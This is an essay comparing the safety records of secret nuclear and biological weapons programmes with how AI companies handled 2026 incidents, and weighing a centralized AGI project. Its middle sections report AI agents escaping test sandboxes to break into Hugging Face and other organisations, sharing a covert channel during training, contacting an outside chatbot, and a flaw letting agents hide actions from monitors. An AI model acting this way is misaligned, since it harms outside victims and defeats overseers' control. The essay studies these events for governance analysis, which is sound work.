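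Even among the known American sites, iodine-131 releases varied widely. ATSDR lists 60,000 curies (2.2 petabecquerels) from the Savannah River plant in South Carolina between 1955 and 1990, about a twelfth of Hanford's total, though both were secretive plutonium plants in the same arms race. Oak Ridge released between 8,000 and 42,000 curies (0.3 to 1.6 petabecquerels) up to 1956, and the width of that range shows how poor the records are.

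The American programme looks better judged by Savannah River than by Hanford, and far worse judged by the Nevada tests. In 1957 Hanford became the first major American nuclear facility to calculate and report its neighbours' radiation doses, according to the Pacific Northwest Laboratory. So a plant can be notorious partly because its staff kept and published better records than others did.

An accident rate requires a measure of how much activity took place, and only the nuclear navies and the power industry have a decent one, in reactor-years. Nobody has a full list of the world's secret weapons laboratories, so nobody can say what fraction of them had a leak. Nor does anyone know how many times workers at Sverdlovsk changed a filter without incident before they may have forgotten one. One failure in twenty thousand changes would suggest that they were careful in a place with no margin for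 error, while one in fifty would suggest that they were not careful at all.

### Hindsight and survival

Hindsight also distorts the judgements in the table, because the same decision looks more foolish if it ends badly. Boeing's 737 MAX design was dangerous before either crash, but if the sensors had happened to work for a few more years, the aircraft might appear in a list of successes. The ignition review has the opposite problem, because everyone now knows that the atmosphere could not burn. Compton did not know that in 1942, so his decisions should be judged on the odds he faced.

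The same applies to the people who failed to see a danger. A fair judgment of them depends on what they knew and what they could easily have found out. Hanford's wartime staff were less to blame for contaminated milk than later officials were for contaminated fish, but they could have tested the milk.

If the Trinity test had set fire to the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to study how the project had handled the risk. Historians will therefore find that the world survived whether the physicists were careful or careless, so survival alone may be no evidence of how careful the project was. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

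Survival would be weak evidence even without this effect. Suppose that a careless project had a one-in-a-hundred chance of burning the atmosphere and a careful one a one-in-ten-thousand chance (both numbers are invented). Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand, and who counted survival as ordinary evidence, would then put the chance that the project had been careful at

$$\frac{0.9999}{0.9999 + 0.99} \approx 50.2\%$$

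So by ordinary reasoning, survival would raise confidence that care was taken from 50% to 50.2%, while someone who accepted the observer effect would stay at 50%. If carelessness had meant a 90% chance of disaster, ordinary reasoning would raise that confidence to about 91%, and someone who accepted the observer effect would still stay at 50%. Philosophers have not settled which approach is right, but the choice makes almost no difference for a risk that the physicists thought tiny.

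Accidents that leave witnesses do not have this problem. A nuclear explosion at Goldsboro in 1961 would have killed a great many people, but others would have survived to record it, so the fact that none happened is ordinary evidence. So is the Navy's long run without a reactor accident. The ignition review's "no harm" outcome deserves almost no weight, because nobody would have survived to record the alternative. Evidence of the physicists' care has to come from their work, such as Bethe's quick check in 1942 and the deliberately pessimistic reaction rates in LA-602.

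## How are competing AI companies handling risk now?

A state AGI project would replace the private companies that now lead the field, so the safety record of secret state weapons programmes should be compared with theirs. Until recently the companies hardly had a safety record, because a misbehaving chatbot can do little damage. That changed with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, often using other software and the internet. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

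The break-ins hurt nobody, and the known damage was small. But the agents acted against their makers' intentions while those makers were racing one another, and the incidents are the best evidence so far of how the industry handles loss of control.

### The break-ins

The companies test whether their models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, partly to learn what criminals could do with the models. The tests should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Most of the known break-ins happened when the isolation failed.

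In July, agents running on several OpenAI models left a sandbox during a test and spent about two and a half days in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and believed that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to similar tests. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attack. His complaint puts the number of agents at about 700, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI noticed only after the attack that its models had shared what amounted to a message board during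 months of training.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives most of the disclosure dates below.

| Company and target | Break-in | Public disclosure | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR |
| OpenAI: Australian government sites | June | By 30 September | The Australian government |
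| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic's staff |
| Google: three companies | May | 18 September | Google, with a newspaper asking questions |
| Meta: one company | Unclear | 5 August | Meta |

On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the same day OpenAI published its detailed account. No other company's account has been checked as thoroughly in public. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company did not name. According to the Anadolu Agency, the earliest case was in April. Google disclosed its break-ins about four months late, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by the security firm Irregular.

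The Australian case is the least well documented. The California complaint says OpenAI's models read non-public data on government websites in June. YAC News, a small outlet, says in *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) that an agent also wrote files to an internal server and that Australia had begun a forensic investigation. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that agents got into foreign governments' health databases.

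The companies disclosed these cases within days or months, while Hanford's neighbours waited about 40 years and the families at Sverdlovsk waited 13. But the quickest disclosure came from the victim, which had noticed the intrusion itself and didn't need anyone's permission to discuss it. Google's delay is better evidence of what a company does when its victims stay quiet.

The public has also heard about only some of the incidents. The complaint says OpenAI had reported 27 losses of control publicly by mid-November but more than 80 to investigators, so roughly two thirds were still unpublished. No court has tested these claims, and the larger figure counts cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mills (2026)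 reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, a total that must include many trivial ones.

Anthropic's review reports both the number of failures and the number of attempts, which the secret weapons programmes almost never did. It counted break-ins at three organisations in 141,000 runs, or one organisation for every 47,000 runs. This rate probably understates the danger of a badly isolated test, since most runs may have had no route to the internet, and it includes only the break-ins that staff recognised.

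### Pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed their own work since the summer. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because of the hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, which it came to rate "Critical", the top level in its safety framework.

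On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in another training run escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to escape their sandboxes, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

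During that pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to release. The company's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and it said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pre-training its next flagship model in January instead of November, although no incident had prompted the delay. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up some of the lost time. Amodei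 says he will extend the delay if progress on security is unsatisfactory in January, but Anthropic will judge that progress itself.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The article says the company has paused general releases too, but the other reports describe only a delay in training.

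Postponing a release and postponing training guard against different dangers. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from criminals who would misuse it. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because those agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI, and some of them ran on a model the public has never used. For loss of control, OpenAI's 11 days without training and Anthropic's six-week delay matter more than the shelved release.

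### How rivals limit a slowdown

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before its models pass certain levels of ability. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if it lacked those safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Voss attributes the change to competitive pressure. The old commitment had not constrained the company while its models were weak, and Anthropic weakened it just as it might have begun to require a pause.

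At about the same time, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models in autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept to that commitment, although it had loosened another safety commitment because of its rivals. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August.

In late July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

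Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why laboratories might race even if they would all rather slow down together. If one of two laboratories carries on, it will overtake a rival that slows and keep up with one that doesn't. Each therefore gains by carrying on whatever the other does, and both end up racing. An agreement to slow down helps only if each can see whether the other is keeping it. Fortune (2026) reports that the employees want means of verification for this reason, so that a slowdown could bind every company at the same time.

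Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that slowing down as models improve was "in everyone's interest" and that he had discussed it with the White House. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown agents cooperating against targets nobody had given them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, though this is an insider's guess.

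His plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work on the inside, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Governments have added to the pressure to build AI first. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

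The executives are probably right that competition limits them, but it limits them less than the prisoner's dilemma implies. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days and Anthropic postponed its next product by six weeks, both without any guarantee that their rivals would do the same. Nobody knows whether either could sustain a year's delay. Executives who say that their rivals leave them no choice also have an interest in believing it, and Amodei's company raised about $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before he announced the delay. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to put off the share sale. But postponing a product is unlikely to please new shareholders, so the delay is some evidence of sincerity.

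### Evaluators, an accord and a lawsuit

Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they do not have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined information. METR can then object in public without revealing what the company removed.

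No other evaluator has that much freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could say because they feared trade secrets would leak. OpenAI has begun its own pilot with METR and three other groups. One of them, Apollo Research, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, according to the Russian business magazine Inc.

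Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends keeping some safety information confidential because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is much like the one that weapons laboratories gave, and is just as hard for outsiders to judge. The second is specific to competing companies, which keep secrets because rivals want to know how their models work, although people are not imprisoned for asking about them.

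In a pilot review published on 22 October, METR and another group, Redwood Research, described several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf makes the strong objection that bank supervisors matter because the state can punish a bank that ignores them, while METR can only publish reports. A company also chooses its own evaluators and could end the arrangement. Publishing does put some pressure on companies, since customers, investors and prosecutors read the reports, but it works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

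The September White House accord covers more companies than these private deals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Its promises of auditors and board committees are voluntary, and no court can enforce them.

State law has more force but covers less. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require an outside audit. A loss of control generally counts as critical only if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that points to a greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 2026 break-ins may therefore not have been covered. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, takes effect in January 2027.

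Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him blaming an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to change how the company tests its models and make it surrender any profits from unsafe practices.

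He is also asking for fines of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times 2{,}500 = 400{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

which OpenAI would barely notice. A court could count differently, for instance by misleading statement, and an order to change the testing would matter far more than the fines. Whatever the outcome, Hanford's neighbours could not have sued over the iodine in 1945, because they did not know about it.

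### Has anyone calculated the odds?

No company is known to have published an AI equivalent of LA-602, the 1946 Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The closest documents are the companies' risk reports. In its first report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, from October 2025, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report. Careful readers may disagree about a risk report because they have to weigh many test results and arguments, whereas a physicist could find a mistake in LA-602 by redoing its calculation.

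thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the reports valuable because they often reveal embarrassing things about the companies. He doubts that a law could make them reliable, because a company that wanted to game them could do so. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps its own policy alongside it.

Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of MIT made the best-known attempt to quantify the risk in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to AGI ends in loss of control, named after the limit on risk that Arthur Compton supposedly set for the atom bomb. They studied one plan for keeping control, in which a weaker, trusted AI supervises a stronger one.

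They borrowed the Elo system that ranks chess players. If the supervisor has rating G and the AI trying to outwit it has rating H, the supervisor succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

A supervisor 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games that resemble supervision, and measured how skill at each game grew with general ability. The games included debates, a party game about spotting liars, and a search for flaws hidden in code.

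Researchers have also asked whether a chain of supervisors would do better, with each AI checking a slightly stronger one. Shorter gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. As an invented example, suppose supervising is easier than escaping, which gives the supervisor a bonus of 400 points. One check across a gap of 400 points then succeeds 50% of the time. Two checks across gaps of 200 each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time, the best result for any chain in this example. With four checks across gaps of 100, all four succeed only 52% of the time.

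With the best chain for each game, the measured success rates across a 400-point gap were about 52% in debate, 14% in the liar-spotting game and 10% or less in the other two. In May 2025 the Guardian reported that Tegmark put the chance of an existential threat from highly advanced AI at 90%. That is similar to the failure rate in the worst games, but the games don't measure real-world risk. Boone reports that OpenAI's researchers also found more capable models harder to supervise.

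The main objection is that AI has no equivalent of the nuclear physics that in 1946 let the Los Alamos physicists put an upper limit on the danger. No known law links skill at a party game to the ability to escape from a data centre, and nobody knows how large the gap between supervisor and supervised will be.

The formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg devised for flawed safety arguments shows how much this matters. Suppose that the oversight model gives a 90% chance of disaster but has only a one-in-ten chance of being the right model. If q is the chance of disaster when the model is wrong, then

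$$\text{total risk} = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9\,q$$

This can be anything from 9% to 99%, depending on q, which the model does not determine. A reassuring number from a theory this uncertain would be no more reliable.

Amodei objects to the idea of a fixed probability, writing that building AI is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" because the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers work. That is true, but a company should still estimate the risk of its own plan. LA-602's calculations also applied to particular bombs, and a different design would have needed new ones. thezvi, who thinks Amodei is not nearly cautious enough, complains that Amodei says AI can be built safely, and promises to stop if it can't, without explaining how he would find out.

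## What carries over to a centralized AGI project?

A government that took over Anthropic would find it as hard as Amodei does to tell whether the next model was safe to build. The argument for a centralized project is that officials would have more time to find out, better security in the meantime and clearer authority to act on the answer.

### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American laboratories would "voluntarily" merge into a national effort. The laboratories might work as government contractors, as Boeing does, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast and isn't confident that the government would run the project well, but he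 prefers a government project to leaving superintelligence to start-ups, which he compares to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner worries most about theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. He thinks only a government could keep the weights from Chinese spies, by vetting and monitoring staff and guarding the data centres. The wartime record weakens this argument, because the Manhattan Project took such precautions and Soviet spies got in anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Ord concluded an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's would leak its key ideas at a similar rate. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving the project little time for safety work.

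A leak would also do more damage now. Stalin's spies brought him designs, but he still needed years to build reactors and a plutonium plant, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them. Aschenbrenner could reply that start-ups would guard the weights even less well than a centralized project, and we can't settle that from the records of the weapons programmes.

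He also wants the project to have a large enough lead that it can slow down for safety. If tests on a new model looked ambiguous, a single project could delay the next training run by three months, while competing companies would first have to agree to wait. The record partly supports this. Rickover could be patient because the American navy was ahead, and Hanford cut its iodine releases by almost 90% within a year or so of the start of the American nuclear monopoly. But a lead doesn't guarantee that the people in charge will choose caution. Los Alamos worked harder after Germany surrendered, and Hanford's releases peaked when it had no rival.

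Aschenbrenner also argues from the chain of command. He thinks no chief executive should hold the equivalent of the nuclear button, because governments have courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, points to the same double standard. Elected governments have held nuclear weapons for eighty years without anyone using them to seize power at home. But this is weak evidence about AI, which, unlike nuclear weapons, could help a government arrest opponents, read everyone's messages and replace officials who refuse to obey.

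Some supporters of a single project add that every separate attempt to build AGI is another chance to get it wrong. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

A single project would then be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 23%. But if the five companies used similar methods, they would tend to fail together, and five attempts would be little riskier than one. To be safer, the single project would have to keep its risk below about 5%. Shared designs seem to lead to shared faults in civilian reactors, where the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

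Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable. He expected officials to ask for an AGI Manhattan Project after a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself. OpenAI's agents did something close to this at Hugging Face in July 2026, and the US government responded with a voluntary accord. His forecast did not come true at this first good chance, but it still could by 2028.

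### The case against

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson reach the opposite verdict in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think centralizing is "probably net bad" but stress how uncertain this is, and they say that anyone who is very confident that centralizing would be good should be less confident.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but the gain might be small, because regulators could restrain the companies anyway and teams inside one project might race each other. Companies can also compete on safety, for instance by exposing a rival's faults. The historical evidence is mixed. Boeing cut corners to keep up with Airbus, while American utilities policed each other, though they barely competed for customers.

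How competition with China would change is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the lead over China and leave more time for a pause. But China might centralize too, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified its project to voters as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop just before the end. The Manhattan Project supports these worries. Stalin gave his bomb project top priority only after Hiroshima, and the American project did not stop when its original reason disappeared.

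Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. Centralizing would therefore do more to keep model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have the strongest motive.

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single AGI project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would leave fewer organisations with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would have no competitive reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI, and it would be closely tied to one president. A charter could promise checks and balances, but a government can repeal a charter more easily than it can create a new competitor. The weapons programmes provide little evidence about coups, but they do show how far a secret project can escape ordinary oversight, since wartime officials hid the bomb's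 budget from most of Congress. Aschenbrenner considers hiding the budget a mistake and suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AGI project.

Daniel Kokotajlo objects to secrecy in an AGI project, whoever owns it. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the project's leaders will hide their success for months because they fear a public backlash and faster rivals. They will tell the president, so that anyone who leaks the news later looks like a traitor to him. A few dozen people will judge whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small number of executives and officials will decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo expects arguments with stakes as high as those over whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". The group will lose control of the AI if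 it misjudges it, and may otherwise hold more power than anyone ever has.

Of all these arguments, Kokotajlo's case for openness has the best historical support. Compton may have had to take his subordinates' word on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and city doctors at Sverdlovsk spent a week trying to identify a disease that the institute could have identified for them. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would speed up the race. He changed his mind partly because he expects foreign governments to find out anyway, and notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. However, the record doesn't show that openness would have few drawbacks, because nobody has tried to build a bomb in public.

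*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. The United States could avoid that danger if China failed to see the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. It could also try to hide its progress, but the project's demand for electricity, chips and researchers makes that difficult. China might also hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the United States would not have a comfortable lead to use for safety work.

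The same assumptions make the other dangers worse. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be the worst kind to lose control of, and whoever commanded it could also use it to overpower their fellow citizens.

History only weakly supports the prediction of war. The United States did not attack Soviet reactors during its four years as the only nuclear power, but American and Israeli strikes on Iran show that governments do attack the nuclear sites of weaker countries. The claim that secrecy would fail is also only partly right. Stalin's spies got into Los Alamos, but Western governments thought Biopreparat was a tenth of its real size until a director defected.

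Katzke and Futerman think both countries would hold back if they trusted each other. In their illustration, read in the order that fits their description, each country scores 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that gives its rival a probability p of holding back should hold back too when

$$10p > 2p + (1 - p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

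So the country needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will show restraint. This encouraging result depends on the invented score of 10 for mutual restraint. If the score were 3, the country would have to be more than 50% confident.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, because Soviet leaders broke it partly out of distrust. The treaty had no inspectors who could have reassured them, which is a point in favour of the verification system that Katzke and Futerman propose.

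### Bombs, germs and software

All these historical arguments assume that AI resembles the old weapons in the ways that made them dangerous or safe.

| Question | Plutonium and bombs | Pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts calculate the hazard beforehand? | Largely | Partly | No agreed method |
| Does the harm stay local? | Mostly close by or downwind | Usually, but an infection can spread | Not if the AI reaches the internet or someone copies it |
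| Do customers want the product? | Not outside governments | Only related vaccines and drugs | Yes, enormously |
| Can a state hide the work? | From citizens, for decades | Yes, for decades | Data centres are hard to hide, but new abilities are easier |
| Does it help its owners to hold power at home? | Very little | Very little | Possibly a great deal |

The weapons record may understate the risk of losing control of an AI, because AI has no equivalent of the physics behind the ignition review. Kokotajlo compares AI with rockets, whose engineers have exact laws of motion and still lose vehicles in tests. The engineers can learn from each explosion and try again, which may not be possible after an AI has escaped.

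Distance protected people from some of the hazards of weapons programmes, as when the Soviet Union moved its anthrax production to a remote town. But moving a data centre to a desert would not contain software that had copied itself elsewhere.

Commercial demand is another difference from the weapons programmes. Poneman (2024) argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that governments can no longer monopolise AI, because private companies own most of it and are racing for market share. In the Manhattan Project, Groves never had to take a popular product away from paying customers or run a business that sold it to them. A state project would also lose the protection that customers can provide by refusing a product, as airlines could with the 737 MAX.

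Critics of the nuclear analogy dispute that an AI race has a finishing line. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI increases by degrees. If that is right, being first matters less and the case for a crash programme is weaker. Katzke and Futerman similarly think that rivals could keep up with gradual gains.

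Gibbons adds that part of the danger from AI comes from releasing models publicly, because malicious people can then misuse them. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful in one respect. Most Americans are uncomfortable that the president alone can order a nuclear launch, and a few company heads now make similarly consequential decisions about AI. Her comparison is awkward for supporters of nationalization, because moving control of AI from a chief executive to the president could leave one person in charge of both AI and nuclear weapons.

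Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, gives the fullest defence of the analogy. Many of these works stress how AI differs from nuclear technology, such as its private development, its rapid progress and the difficulty inspectors would have in detecting software. Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps people recognize policies that would fail, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, American officials seriously proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

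Nuclear history is defensible as a source of ideas, but using it to predict how often an AGI project would have accidents requires the two to be similar. Human behaviour probably transfers better than accident rates. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds the bomb scientists' reasons for carrying on "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. Haste, concealment and officials judging the safety of their own programmes are also human behaviour, and nothing about software would prevent them.

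### How the verdict depends on the catastrophe

A project's secrecy, ownership, lack of domestic competition and foreign rivalry can affect the risk of losing control of AI differently from the risk of power concentration. Most of the entries on power concentration are based on reasoning rather than historical evidence, since no weapons programme produced a tool for governing people.

| Feature | Effect on loss of control | Effect on power concentration |
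|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Probably worse, since fewer people can find a mistake, though hiding the weights helps | Worse, since citizens can't resist what they don't know about |
| State ownership | Unclear, since a state can afford to wait but judges its own safety | Probably worse if AI joins the army and police under one command, though voters can remove a government |
| No domestic rivals | Probably better, since the project can pause without a competitor overtaking it | Worse, since nobody at home could match it and fewer could expose it |
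| Foreign rivalry | Worse, since it gives a reason to hurry | Probably worse, since it justifies emergency powers, though losing to a dictatorship would also concentrate power |

Removing domestic rivals is the feature of centralizing that most clearly reduces the risk of losing control of AI while increasing the risk of extreme power concentration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that centralizing would cut the first risk by a third and raise the second from 3% to 9%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralizing would then be worthwhile only if the original risk of losing control were above 18%, because a third of that risk must exceed the 6 percentage points added to the other. Hadshar and Davidson put the danger from AI that acts against its makers' intentions below 10%, so on these numbers they are right to oppose centralizing. Someone who put the danger at 50% would be right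 to support it.

However, people who are very pessimistic about control do not always favour a single project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of losing control as high both for an American national project and for lightly regulated companies, because they think superintelligence built soon would probably escape control whoever built it. They think a national project would carry less risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists, but more risk of war and of locking in an authoritarian regime. The case for centralizing therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risk of losing control. Barnett and Scher think it would hardly reduce that risk, and they prefer an international halt.

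The Manhattan Project's leaders also took more care over atmospheric ignition, which threatened them too, than over fallout. Officials running an AGI project might set similar priorities. Losing control of AI would threaten them as ignition did, though they would have to believe it could happen. Power concentration is more like fallout, because the people in charge would be safe from it and might benefit. A state project could therefore be fairly careful about losing control of its AI while neglecting everyone else's freedom.

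### Keeping central direction and dropping the rest

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the American government has centralized AGI development and proposes seven features to make the project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether it should centralize. Six of the features have a clear counterpart in the history of the weapons programmes.

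| Feature | How it would work | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangerous abilities quickly, and a stand-in can argue an anonymous dissenter's case | Security officials forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving |
| Pause rules | Any technical worker can stop a training run, and longer pauses need senior approval | Hanford kept up its wartime pace after the war |
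| Board with binding powers | Civilian experts can refuse permission to train or use a model | Nobody had the job of refusing the Green Run |
| Audit and risk estimates | A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | Only people close to the problem checked the ignition argument |
| Intelligence division | Analysts who don't build the AI track foreign progress | Fear of a German bomb outlasted the German programme |
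| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with AI treaties | The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how far AI may speed up AI development | None |

The board is probably the most valuable feature. Hastings-Woodhouse partly models it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but would give it the power to forbid activities, which that board lacks. An AGI board would also need to be free of any duty to deliver AGI. The Atomic Energy Commission had legal power over Hanford, but agreed to the Green Run because it also had to serve the weapons programme.

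Before each major step, such as training a model or letting it do research inside the project, technical staff would have to convince a large majority of the board that the step was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would delay AGI. A government that had centralized the work to beat China would therefore be under pressure to weaken or ignore the rules, as happened to Hanford's precautions under race pressure in 1949.

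The plan for automated research addresses a danger that the weapons programmes never faced, which is that AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI. If this made development 30 times faster, human reviewers might need at least 30 times as many hours to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore set a hard limit on the speed-up.

Verification will also be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but running a program in a data centre leaves no physical trace that would show whether it was permitted. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building controls into the chips, which would take years.

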